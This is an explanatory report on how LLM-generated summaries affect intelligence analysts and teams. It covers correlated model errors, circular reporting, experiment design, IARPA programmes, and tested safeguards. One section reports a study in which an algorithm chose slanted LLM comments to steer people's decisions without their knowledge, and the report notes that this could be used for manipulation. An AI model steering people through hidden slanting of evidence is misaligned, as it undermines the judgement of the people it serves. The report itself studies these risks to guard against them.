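Colleagues, managers and editors review the assessment of country A before it reaches the minister, and any of them could catch a mistake that an LLM introduced. But if they all rely on the same AI summary, they may all believe the same false claim.

Experiments on individuals can't show which outcome is more likely. In the earlier invented example, 40% of analysts repeated an AI summary's false claim about the bridging equipment. If a team of five such analysts check independently, the chance that all five miss the error is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If four of them follow the fifth, the chance is 40%.

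### The effective number of independent judgements

Suppose that n analysts each estimate the probability of an attack and the team takes the average. Let v be the variance of each analyst's error and r the correlation between any two analysts' errors. The variance of the team's error is then

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance is v/n. Averaging n correlated estimates is therefore as good as averaging a smaller number of independent ones:

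effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The last column below assumes that each analyst is typically off by 20 percentage points.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number, five analysts | Effective number, ten analysts | Error of the average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

As a team grows, its effective number of independent analysts approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between the analysts' errors. When r is 0.6, that number never exceeds 1.7, so an agency gains little by adding reviewers unless they bring different information.

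Like the earlier formula for combining two estimates, this one assumes that each analyst's errors average to zero. If every analyst adopts an LLM's ten-point overstatement, adding more analysts won't reduce it. Real teams also argue over their estimates instead of averaging them. One analyst who has looked at the satellite image can persuade the other four, and the team then does better than the formula predicts. It does worse if a senior colleague who has read only the summary overrules that analyst.

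### Why gains for individuals can shrink in a team

Take the earlier example in which an analyst is typically off by 20 points and the AI by 15, with independent errors. The analyst does best by giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.64, which cuts the error from 20 points to 12. Now suppose that five such analysts all see the same AI estimate and give it the same weight, w. The AI's error enters all five final estimates, and averaging cannot remove it. If T is the typical error of the five analysts' average without AI, the variance of the team's error is

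w² × 15² + (1 − w)² × T²

T is 8.9 points if the analysts' own errors are independent of each other, and 12 points if those errors have a correlation of 0.2.

| Weight on the AI | Error of one analyst | Error of five, own errors independent | Error of five, own errors correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 8.9 | 12.0 |
| 0.26 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.39 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.50 | 12.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
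| 0.64 | 12.0 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

If the analysts' errors are fully independent to begin with, giving the AI the weight that is best for each analyst makes the team's estimate worse than it was without AI. Full independence is an extreme case, because colleagues who read the same reports usually share some errors already. In this example, the harm disappears once the correlation between their own errors exceeds about 0.08. At a correlation of 0.2, the AI improves the team's estimate by only 1.5 points, compared with 8 points for each analyst alone. An experiment on individuals would therefore greatly overstate the benefit to the team and lead to too high a weight on the AI.

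Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one shared system algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the problem in 2021. They showed that even when a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker, it can produce worse results overall than noisier, independent evaluators, because its failures are correlated.

### How closely the errors of LLMs match

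Asking an LLM the same question several times adds little independent information. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on two-choice questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better. The correlation between models from different developers was 0.40, and ten forecasters with that correlation would be equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

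Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to a late stage of training, in which a model learns to produce the answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. The same training can therefore improve the advice an LLM gives one analyst while reducing the variety of advice it gives five. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations.

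Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used questions closer to intelligence work. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast the answers to 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. At that correlation, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

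Part of the 0.77 comes from the way Spiro measures error, not from any fault in the models. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two forecasters correctly give a 30% chance to each of a hundred events. Both have an error of −0.7 on the events that happen and 0.3 on the rest, so their errors have a correlation of 1. A fair comparison with human forecasters would require calculating the same figure for them on the same 568 questions.

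Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the researcher compares. An agency that reports a correlation between its analysts' errors should therefore also report the correlation without AI on the same cases.

### Whether people who use AI come to agree

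LLMs with correlated errors harm a team only if its members adopt those errors. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts shifted towards the LLMs' forecasts, but after Spiro adjusted for the crowd's movement towards the true outcome, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant.

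This is weak evidence that people are immune. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. The study also compared forecasts made before November 2022 with the first ones made after 1 February 2023. Few forecasters can have built LLMs into their routine by then, and none could have consulted the study's three models, which did not yet exist. The crowd was far more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best of them, so its members had little reason to follow an LLM.

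Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, the crowd erred most on much the same subjects as the LLMs later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Five points are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the idea that LLMs learn human mistakes from their training text. If so, an analyst who never opens the AI summary might still share some of its errors.

Experiments on slanted summaries give a rough idea of how much agreement a shared text can create. In Xu and colleagues' study of search results, summaries of benefits and summaries of harms each moved attitudes about 0.26 standard deviations, in opposite directions. If each team of five read one of the two at random, and its members were otherwise independent, their attitudes would have a correlation of about 0.06, and the five would provide about as much information as four independent analysts. A prominent number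 could have a larger effect, since Israeli analysts' judgments differed by almost ten months depending on which of Yoffe and Matania's two missile estimates they saw.

### AI text that returns as corroboration

Analysts give more weight to a claim when several independent sources support it. In circular reporting, several documents repeat one source's claim, so it appears to have several independent sources. Suppose a source reports that country A's brigades will stay at the border after their exercise. On Monday an LLM includes the report in a summary. The analyst who covers country B quotes the summary in a weekly update, and the analyst who covers A's economy cites the update in a paper on fuel supplies. On Friday another LLM summarises all three documents and writes that "multiple reports indicate" that the brigades will stay.

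Bayes' rule shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the analyst starts at 25%, and the source is right 70% of the time whether or not the brigades will stay. One report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and raises the probability to 44%. Three independent reports would do so three times and raise it to 81%. An analyst who reads Friday's summary as three independent reports therefore moves from "unlikely" to "very likely", even though all the information came from one person.

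Intelligence agencies made similar mistakes long before LLMs. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) describes the case of Curveball, a fabricator who supplied virtually all the American intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers did not learn of the fabrications. LLMs make circular reporting harder to spot because they reword what they copy. An editor may notice an odd phrase repeated in three documents but miss a claim that is worded differently in each. Checking each citation doesn't solve this problem, because every document does contain the claim.

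A reviewer has to follow the citations back to the original collection and count the separate origins. Friday's summary cites three documents but has one origin. Software can help if it records the source of each claim as the claim is written. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020) describes such a system, in which changing the confidence in a source, or refuting it, updates every conclusion that depends on it. The record has to cover the AI's text as well as the analysts', or reviewers won't be able to trace claims back past the first summary.

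Researchers can measure circular reporting in an exercise by putting a false claim with a distinctive detail, such as "14 bridging vehicles", in an AI summary and searching later documents for that detail. They would record how many documents repeat the claim, how many cite the AI summary as its origin, and how many analysts count it as more than one piece of evidence. The exercise needs its own closed archive so that the claim cannot reach real reports.

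### The Procter & Gamble experiment

The largest relevant experiment on teams comes from a consumer goods company. Between May and July 2024, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, asked 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as new products or packaging. A computer assigned them at random to one of four groups:

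| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 154 people | 155 people |
| Working in pairs | 115 pairs | 126 pairs |

Each pair had one research specialist and one commercial specialist, who met by video and submitted a single proposal. The AI users had an hour of training with a tool built on GPT-4. Several independent evaluators scored the proposals. People who worked alone with AI produced proposals of about the same quality as pairs without it.

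The AI also made the two professions' proposals more alike. Without it, research specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists tended to propose commercial ones. With it, both produced a more balanced mix. This convergence is probably good for product development, but it could help or harm an intelligence team. A missile specialist who uses an LLM may remember to consider A's economy, though the team may lose a disagreement that would have exposed a mistake.

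Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the right unit of analysis, assigning whole pairs to a condition and counting each pair's proposal as one result. With 115 pairs in one condition and 126 in the other, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations between pairs with and without AI.

The experiment doesn't measure whether colleagues catch an AI's errors. The task of proposing new packaging has no known correct answer, and the published outcomes cover the quality of the solutions, the mix of expertise and the participants' emotions. Pairs did not record their separate judgements before talking, so nobody can calculate how far their errors matched. A manager should therefore not conclude that an analyst with an LLM no longer needs a reviewer. An analyst with an LLM and an analyst with a reviewer may write equally good proposals and still differ greatly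 in how often they let a false claim through. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which team performance fell even though the AI was better than people at the task.

The researchers kept every prompt and answer and transcribed the pairs' conversations. Such records would be useful to an intelligence agency because researchers could use them to follow a claim from the AI's answer, through the discussion, to the finished text.

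### A team version of the country A experiment

The country A experiment needs three groups of five-person teams to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of sharing the same AI summary. Teams in the first group would receive only the dossier. In the second group, all five teammates would receive the same AI summary with one seeded error. In the third, each teammate would receive a different summary with a different seeded error. Everyone in the second and third groups would therefore see one false claim, but teammates would see the same one only in the second group. If more false claims go uncorrected in the second group than in the third, the difference is due to sharing the summary.

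The computer has to assign whole teams to work with or without AI summaries, because members who read a summary would pass on what it said to teammates who were meant to work without AI. Each outside reviewer should see only one report on each dossier, because a reviewer who has caught the false claim in one team's report will look for it in the next.

Each team would work in five steps:

1. Every member reads alone and privately records a probability, the main reasons and the reports that support them.
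2. The team discusses the case, and every member privately records a second probability.
3. One member writes the draft.
4. The other members comment, as in normal coordination.
5. The outside reviewer edits the report.

The private records from the first step help show whether five identical answers after the discussion arose because the summary misled everyone or because one confident member did. Recording a view can change later judgements, so half of the teams in each group could skip the private records for comparison.

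The false claim may disappear at any step. Invented results for 24 teams that shared one summary might look like this:

| Stage | Teams in which the false claim is present |
|---|---|
| AI summary | 24 |
| Private notes of at least one member | 20 |
| First draft | 12 |
| After colleagues' comments | 8 |
| Finished report | 6 |

In this example, colleagues and the reviewer removed the claim from half of the drafts that contained it. The private notes show what went wrong in the six remaining teams. If nobody in a team had opened the satellite image, the team had failed to check the claim. If one member had written "equipment still in depot" and the claim survived anyway, the team had the right information and failed to use it. The two failures need different remedies, but they look the same in a count of finished reports.

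Researchers can also use the first private estimates to calculate r. They need many dossiers, and should compare r in teams with a shared summary to r in teams without AI on the same dossiers. Surprising outcomes affect both groups alike, so this comparison avoids much of the difficulty with Spiro's figure. Researchers can also pair analysts from different teams who read the same summary but never met. If their errors match as closely as those of teammates, discussion can't be the cause. Repeating this comparison with the second private estimates shows how much agreement the discussion added.

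### How many teams are enough

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, half a standard deviation, at the usual 5% significance level. If the analysts worked alone, each group would need 64 of them. Teammates influence each other and share a summary, so their results are partly repetitions of each other. The researchers have to multiply the 64 by

1 + (n − 1)ρ

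where n is the size of a team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' results. This is the same expression that appears in the formula for the effective number. With teams of five and a correlation of 0.2, it comes to 1.8, and 64 × 1.8 is 115.2. Each group therefore needs at least 116 analysts, which means 24 full teams.

| Correlation between teammates | Analysts per group | Teams of five per group |
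|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 116 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 218 | 44 |
| 1 | 320 | 64 |

An experiment that ignored the correlation and used 13 teams per group would be too small. If its analysis also treated the 65 analysts as independent, it would produce too many false positives.

The right value of ρ depends on what the researchers measure. Private estimates from before the discussion might correlate at 0.2. After an hour of discussion the members may nearly agree, and ρ could approach 1. A finished report gives one result per team, so the last row applies, and an experiment with three groups would need 64 teams in each, or 960 analysts in total. Few agencies could manage that. Researchers could instead use teams of two or three, as Procter & Gamble did with pairs, or give each team several dossiers and average its scores to reduce the effect of luck. They could also test only for large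 effects. Detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations would take 26 teams per group.

### Scoring the finished reports

Researchers need a measure of quality in addition to the Brier score, because how well a report is argued doesn't determine whether it turns out to be right. They can ask experienced analysts to score the reports against ODNI's analytic standards without telling them which teams used AI. Software should first remove labels and formatting that would give this away. The raters should also guess which reports involved AI, so researchers can check whether the blinding worked.

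Fluent writing makes reasoning especially hard to measure, because an LLM may improve a report's style without improving its argument. In 2021 IARPA asked outside experts how to measure the quality of reasoning in analytic reports, including how well raters agree and how a method separates good reasoning from good writing (reprinted in SAM Daily, 2021). One precaution is to have an editor who doesn't know which teams used AI rewrite all the reports in the same plain style, without changing the arguments, before anyone scores them.

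Raters also disagree with each other, which makes real differences harder to detect. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of the variation reflects real differences between reports, the average of k raters has a reliability of

0.4k / (1 + 0.4(k − 1))

With three raters, the reliability of the scores is 0.67. The number of teams an experiment needs is inversely proportional to this reliability, so an experiment that would need 64 teams per group with perfectly reliable scores needs 96 with three raters and 160 with one. Hiring more raters is much cheaper than finding more teams.

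It is also uncertain whether the standards measure good reasoning. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* tested this with reasoning problems from an IARPA programme on teams of analysts. The problems had known solutions and contained all the information needed to solve them, so the researchers could compare quality scores with the correct answers, which is rarely possible with real intelligence questions.

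### IARPA's REASON programme

IARPA adopted a similar scoring method for REASON, a programme to build AI tools that comment on an analyst's draft. According to HSToday, the software is meant to find evidence missing from the draft, including contrary evidence, identify strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning, and turn these findings into useful comments. Analysts could then use or ignore the comments, much as they do with a grammar checker. The programme's designers wanted a method that takes little effort, because many structured analytic techniques take so long that analysts seldom use them.

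According to IARPA's *REASON*, an independent team evaluates the systems, rather than their developers. In answers to prospective bidders in 2023, IARPA said each phase would end with a "final exam" in which people write reports with the software's help. Raters would score the reports on six of ODNI's nine standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. IARPA also planned tests on classified material and would give the developers only unclassified summaries of them. When asked how a system should tell real strengths from apparent ones, IARPA gave the example of the difference between a well-reasoned report and a well-written one.

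REASON's final exam is for "individuals, not teams", so the program could show that its comments improve one analyst's report without showing what happens when five analysts receive the same comments. For each draft, the evidence-finding software returns up to eight items from the archive. If every member of a team relied on the same eight, they would all miss anything the search ranked ninth or lower. IARPA gives less credit for redundant items, which should encourage variety within each list, but not between analysts.

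No test results from REASON appear to be public. As of February 2026, the programme's web page did not name the companies or universities taking part. Proposals were due in May 2023 and IARPA planned nearly four years of work, so on that schedule the programme would finish in about 2027.

### SmartBook

The most detailed published study of an LLM tool with working analysts is older and much smaller. *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that collects news articles, groups them into events, generates questions about each event and uses LLMs to write short answers with links to the sources. Ten military analysts with one to ten years' experience writing intelligence reports tried it on news about Russia's war in Ukraine, and two people with experience on Canadian government boards tried it as readers.

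The analysts checked sources thoroughly at first and less as they came to trust the system. Eight of the ten agreed that its information was accurate and reliable. Three saw no need for further research before trusting it, while another three did. The decline in checking resembles what experiments on automation have found, but it may have been reasonable if the early checks turned up few mistakes. Gangi Reddy and colleagues planted no errors, so they couldn't tell whether the analysts had reduced their checking too soon.

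In an automated test, 97% of the sentences in SmartBook's summaries had a citation, but the cited passages fully supported only about 69% of the sentences, so there was some reason to keep checking. A colleague who sees a link after every sentence may assume that someone has already verified the text.

In a separate test, one expert analyst edited 94 of the summaries until they met professional standards. The expert left 15% of them unchanged, added a great deal of text to the others, and deleted only 2.3% of the original content. Gangi Reddy and colleagues took this as a sign that the summaries make good first drafts, but the expert may also have accepted sentences that a fresh draft would not have contained. Having a second expert write from the same articles without the summaries could have tested this. The expert classified more than half of the faults as omissions and 18.6% as inaccuracies.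 If every member of a team starts from the same summary, omissions are harder to catch than inaccuracies.

The study collected individual participants' opinions of the system but did not measure team performance. It also had no group without the tool, and the system used early versions of GPT. In interviews, six of the ten analysts preferred to leave most of the work to the AI and compared their own role to reviewing a junior colleague's draft. Shared errors are worth testing for in teams that work this way, because five drafts from the same LLM may all contain the same mistake, whereas five human juniors would each make their own.

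### BENGAL

IARPA came close to funding work on such shared blind spots through BENGAL, its programme on the flaws of LLMs. *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), a draft description of the research, listed "biases and induction of diverse analytical perspectives" first among four topics. Under this topic, IARPA sought ways to measure an LLM's bias relative to a collection of texts, find analysts' blind spots from their conversations with LLMs, and generate the perspectives those analysts had missed. Another topic, on unreliable sources, included methods for "quantifying source corroboration", which could help expose circular reporting.

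By February 2026, IARPA's *BENGAL* programme page listed only three topics: hallucinations, the safe handling of sensitive information, and poisoned sources. It described a two-year effort beginning in 2026, with Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California as the main contractors and Los Alamos National Laboratory as the tester. The page reported no results and did not explain the missing topic. IARPA may have received no suitable proposals, or may be pursuing the subject elsewhere. The remaining topics concern an LLM's output and sources, so a contractor could meet their goals without measuring the judgement of analysts or teams.

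## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Until IARPA's programmes publish results, agencies have to rely on other research to protect analysts, most of which tested safeguards on lay people or other professions. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which agencies already teach, is the safeguard that has been best tested on working analysts, and the results were poor.

### Recording a judgement first

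If the analyst who covers country A writes down "40%" before opening the AI draft, the draft can't have influenced that figure. Recording the estimate first is meant to prevent anchoring. It also keeps the analyst's estimate independent of the AI's, which makes the two worth combining.

The evidence that people also reach better final answers is mixed. In one-off decisions, according to a research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to an answer first or withholding information from them reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But in Agudo and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of judging first nearly disappeared once everyone had seen the AI's mistake. In Chen and colleagues' study, recording an answer did not fully protect participants from the influence of the LLM's reasoning. An analyst who writes down 40% will have a record of that figure but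 may still abandon it after reading a persuasive draft.

The main drawback is the time required. Reading all sixty reports takes four hours, so an analyst who has to finish them before opening the AI summary saves no reading time. Reading ten would take about 40 minutes and allow a rough first estimate. The analyst should choose those ten, because an AI ranking would let the AI influence the estimate. It is unclear how much protection a rough estimate would give, but the agency would gain a record of first estimates, which it needs to measure weight of advice and appropriate reliance.

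### Questions that force reflection

Cognitive forcing functions are software features that make people stop and think before they can continue. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that these features reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). People often found the most effective versions frustrating.

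Ghosh and colleagues tested newer versions on 214 people who did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, and another answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental workload. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better, or even worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so an agency that let its analysts choose might end up with the less effective prompt.

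An equivalent question for country A would be "What does this draft assume about why the second brigade received its order?" But success on writing tasks may not carry over to forecasts. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Judging whether A will attack is more like judging whether a patient will become violent than like reviewing a writing plan.

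Forcing functions can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which they may have worsened automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. An analyst who sees the same question forty times a week may learn to type any answer that dismisses it. It is probably better to save such questions for judgements where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Links from claims to sources

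Linking each claim to its source makes the claim easier to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. If links work the same way, they should help most with single facts. An analyst can check in a minute whether A's bridging equipment has moved if the link opens the satellite image, but checking the claim that "an attack is likely" still means reading most of the reports. Links also do little to counter emphasis framing.

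In one experiment on LLM answers reviewed in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. This benefit depends on people continuing to open the sources, and the analysts who tried SmartBook checked less as they came to trust it.

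### PaperTrail

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, a tool that splits an LLM's answer and the source documents into individual claims and matches them. It then shows which claims in the answer have support, which do not, and which relevant claims from the sources are missing. The list of missing claims could be especially useful to analysts, because the links in a summary don't lead to reports that the summary leaves out.

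The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 NASA scientists and engineers, most of them with more than five years' experience. Each participant edited two LLM-written drafts of about 300 words on research into Mars missions, using PaperTrail for one and ordinary source links for the other. The target was about 20 minutes per draft.

| Average score | Source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
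| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability of the tool | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations, and usability also fell significantly. The changes in reliance and confidence were not statistically significant.

The lower trust doesn't show that people checked more carefully. The study measured trust with a questionnaire, and irritation with the tool may explain some of the drop. Participants complained about clutter, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds on average to answer a new question. Those who found PaperTrail harder to use also tended to trust the LLM less, with a correlation of 0.73.

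The reliance score doesn't measure checking either, because it is roughly the share of the draft's wording that survived editing. Someone who changes nothing scores 1, whether they checked every claim and found it correct or checked none. If 150 of a draft's words count towards the score, inserting one "not" to correct its worst error lowers the score by less than 0.01. The researchers didn't plant errors in the drafts, so they couldn't tell whether PaperTrail helped people catch more mistakes.

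The experiment could also have missed a moderate change in reliance. If participants' two reliance scores correlated at 0.5, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.15. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because slow responses had kept them from engaging with the information, but an agency could not exclude such analysts from its work.

More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". A tool that reveals unsupported claims is unlikely to help much if managers leave analysts no time to act on what it shows.

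### Directing attention without giving an answer

An AI can also point to something important and leave the judgement to the person. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only marked the moment as critical. In a third set, players had no help.

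Both kinds of help were better than none. Seeing the best move gave players the largest immediate improvement, but they then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. When the AI flagged the moment without recommending a move, the immediate improvement was smaller, but they also played better afterwards. Flags gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of recommended moves, though less experienced players gained less from flags.

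For country A, the AI might write "Look again at the satellite image from 8 June" and leave out its 30% estimate. The analyst would then have no number to anchor on or conclusion to copy. This could suit specialists who know what to look for, though checking the image takes more time and effort than reading an answer.

The chess result depends on an AI that is extremely good at recognising critical moments. An LLM that flags intelligence reports will make more mistakes, and analysts may overlook whatever it doesn't flag, as readers did in the breast-screening study. Flagging may therefore replace commission errors with omission errors.

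### LLM commentary on a recommendation

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM's comments help people judge another AI's recommendation. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. A statistical model recommended an answer, and GPT-4 commented on how each fact about the person might have contributed to it. In the first experiment, with 284 people across the two tasks, the comments had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance, whether people saw them all at once or one at a time.

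In a second experiment, with 844 people, an algorithm chose which comments to show. It predicted what the participant would have answered alone, combined this with the model's recommendation to get a target answer, and picked the comments most likely to lead the participant to that target. People then followed wrong recommendations less often than with any other form of AI help in the experiment, on both tasks. They also needed fewer comments. Accuracy rose on the income task, but the researchers reported no significant gain over the recommendation alone on the reoffending task.

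The method works by slanting the evidence. Between 64% and 69% of the comments supported the recommendation when it matched the target, compared with only 11% to 15% when it didn't. This is emphasis framing used to improve decisions, and participants may have become more accurate by following a hidden hint, without getting better at spotting mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to manipulate decisions. The algorithm also needs many past cases with known answers, which agencies rarely have for questions like whether A will attack.

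### Several models and assigned dissenters

A second LLM may catch a mistake the first one made. But LLMs make many of the same mistakes, so agreement between them adds little evidence that a claim is correct. Disagreement is more useful because it helps the analyst quickly decide which claims to check first.

To reduce confirmation bias, a team can assign a dissenter, a colleague whose job is to argue against its judgement. The evidence that this works is mostly indirect. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reviews some of it. In one experiment, people were less likely to dismiss conflicting evidence when they imagined how they would have responded if it had pointed the other way. In another, with nine groups of three students, confirmation bias was weaker in groups whose members started with different beliefs. Those students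 held their beliefs sincerely, and a colleague who is only assigned to disagree may have less influence.

An LLM could write the case against an attack in seconds, which would save the dissenter's time. But it can write an equally fluent case against a correct judgement, and analysts would have to check its claims too.

### Labels on AI-written text

Labelling AI-written passages takes almost no time, and might have led officials to question the report on the Chinese ship sooner.

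But the experiments with West Point cadets and physicians suggested that knowing the source may not change how people use the content. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite tests in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance. Marking the words an LLM was unsure about also reduced it, but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them rely on the LLM appropriately.

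If most documents contain some AI text, a general label gives readers no reason to examine one more closely than another. A more specific label, such as "AI identified the cargo; nobody has compared this with the manifest", might work better. It could also show whether the AI used the official probability terms.

### Training

The most promising results come from training that lets people practise and learn from feedback. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Morewedge and others in which people played a video game that measured their confirmation bias, explained it and gave them personal feedback. One session reduced the bias for at least two months. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) mentions another study in which training in Bayesian reasoning made intelligence analysts' probability judgements more coherent.

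Neither study tested resistance to AI errors, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training does not prevent automation bias. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest this is because people develop good intuition from stable patterns and feedback, but LLM errors are unpredictable and editors seldom learn whether their changes made a text more accurate. Exercises with planted errors could at least provide that feedback. They would take analysts away from other work, and an agency should test whether any improvement lasts once errors become rare again.

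### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

A 2004 US law requires the use of structured analytic techniques, according to *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*. Dhami and colleagues tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on 50 UK intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, were trained in ACH and used it, while the other half worked however they liked.

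The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, twelve facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%. Mandel and colleagues analysed the same analysts' probability estimates and their ratings of how useful each fact was.

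| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their earlier scoring | 64% | 100% |
| Average error of probability estimates, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the facts | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The differences in choosing the right tribe and in average error were not statistically significant. ACH clearly helped analysts recognise which facts were useful, but within the ACH group, analysts who rated the facts better did not tend to give more accurate probabilities.

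One reason may be that ACH has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility is to begin with. On the twelve facts alone, the man fits the Acanda tribe slightly better than the Conda. But the Acanda make up only 5% of the population and the Conda 30%, so he is much more likely to be Conda. An analyst who weighed the facts perfectly but ignored the population shares would choose the wrong tribe. The same mistake could affect the assessment of country A. If exercises are far more common than attacks, an exercise may be more likely even when the evidence fits an attack slightly better.

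The study could reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.8 standard deviations. It also gave analysts all four hypotheses, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps them think of possibilities they would otherwise miss. Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that doesn't help on such a tidy problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. That argument is reasonable for weighing evidence, but less so for generating hypotheses.

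Another experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to UK analysts, using a scenario drawn from intelligence on Iraq's weapons. It found no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to give information extra weight because it comes early or late. This study was also small, with about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A meta-analysis, *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, found no compelling evidence that these biases work differently in intelligence scenarios than in others. This gives some support to applying results from other fields to intelligence work, though a similar scenario does not make lay participants equivalent to experienced analysts.

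None of these studies involved AI, but they show that an agency can't assume its existing techniques will protect analysts from a slanted AI draft. If an LLM also fills in the matrix, the technique may just reproduce the LLM's omissions.

Mandel and colleagues had more success correcting the analysts' estimates arithmetically. The four tribes' probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the analysts' totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. Adjusting each analyst's figures as little as possible to make them add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted estimates cut it to 9, and most of the gain from averaging came from the first three analysts. These corrections take almost none of the analysts' time. However, averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount, so smoothing out extreme estimates accounted for much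 of the improvement. Averaging also helps less when analysts share an AI's errors.

### Official proposals

A 2026 proposal from within the US intelligence community, though not official policy, calls for records of what AI contributed and which prompts analysts used, stronger requirements for dissent and structured techniques, the use of several AI models alongside human judgement, training in AI's limitations, and audits of AI-assisted work.

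Recording prompts is more useful than a simple label because a reviewer could see, for example, that an analyst had asked only for signs of an attack. The case for requiring more structured techniques is weak until agencies test which ones work. Audits could provide the data for such tests, but only if they include successes. An agency that reviews only failures will find many cases in which analysts followed AI analysis that was wrong, but won't learn how often they were right to follow it. The proposal also doesn't ask analysts to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, although this adds little work when they have to read the evidence anyway.

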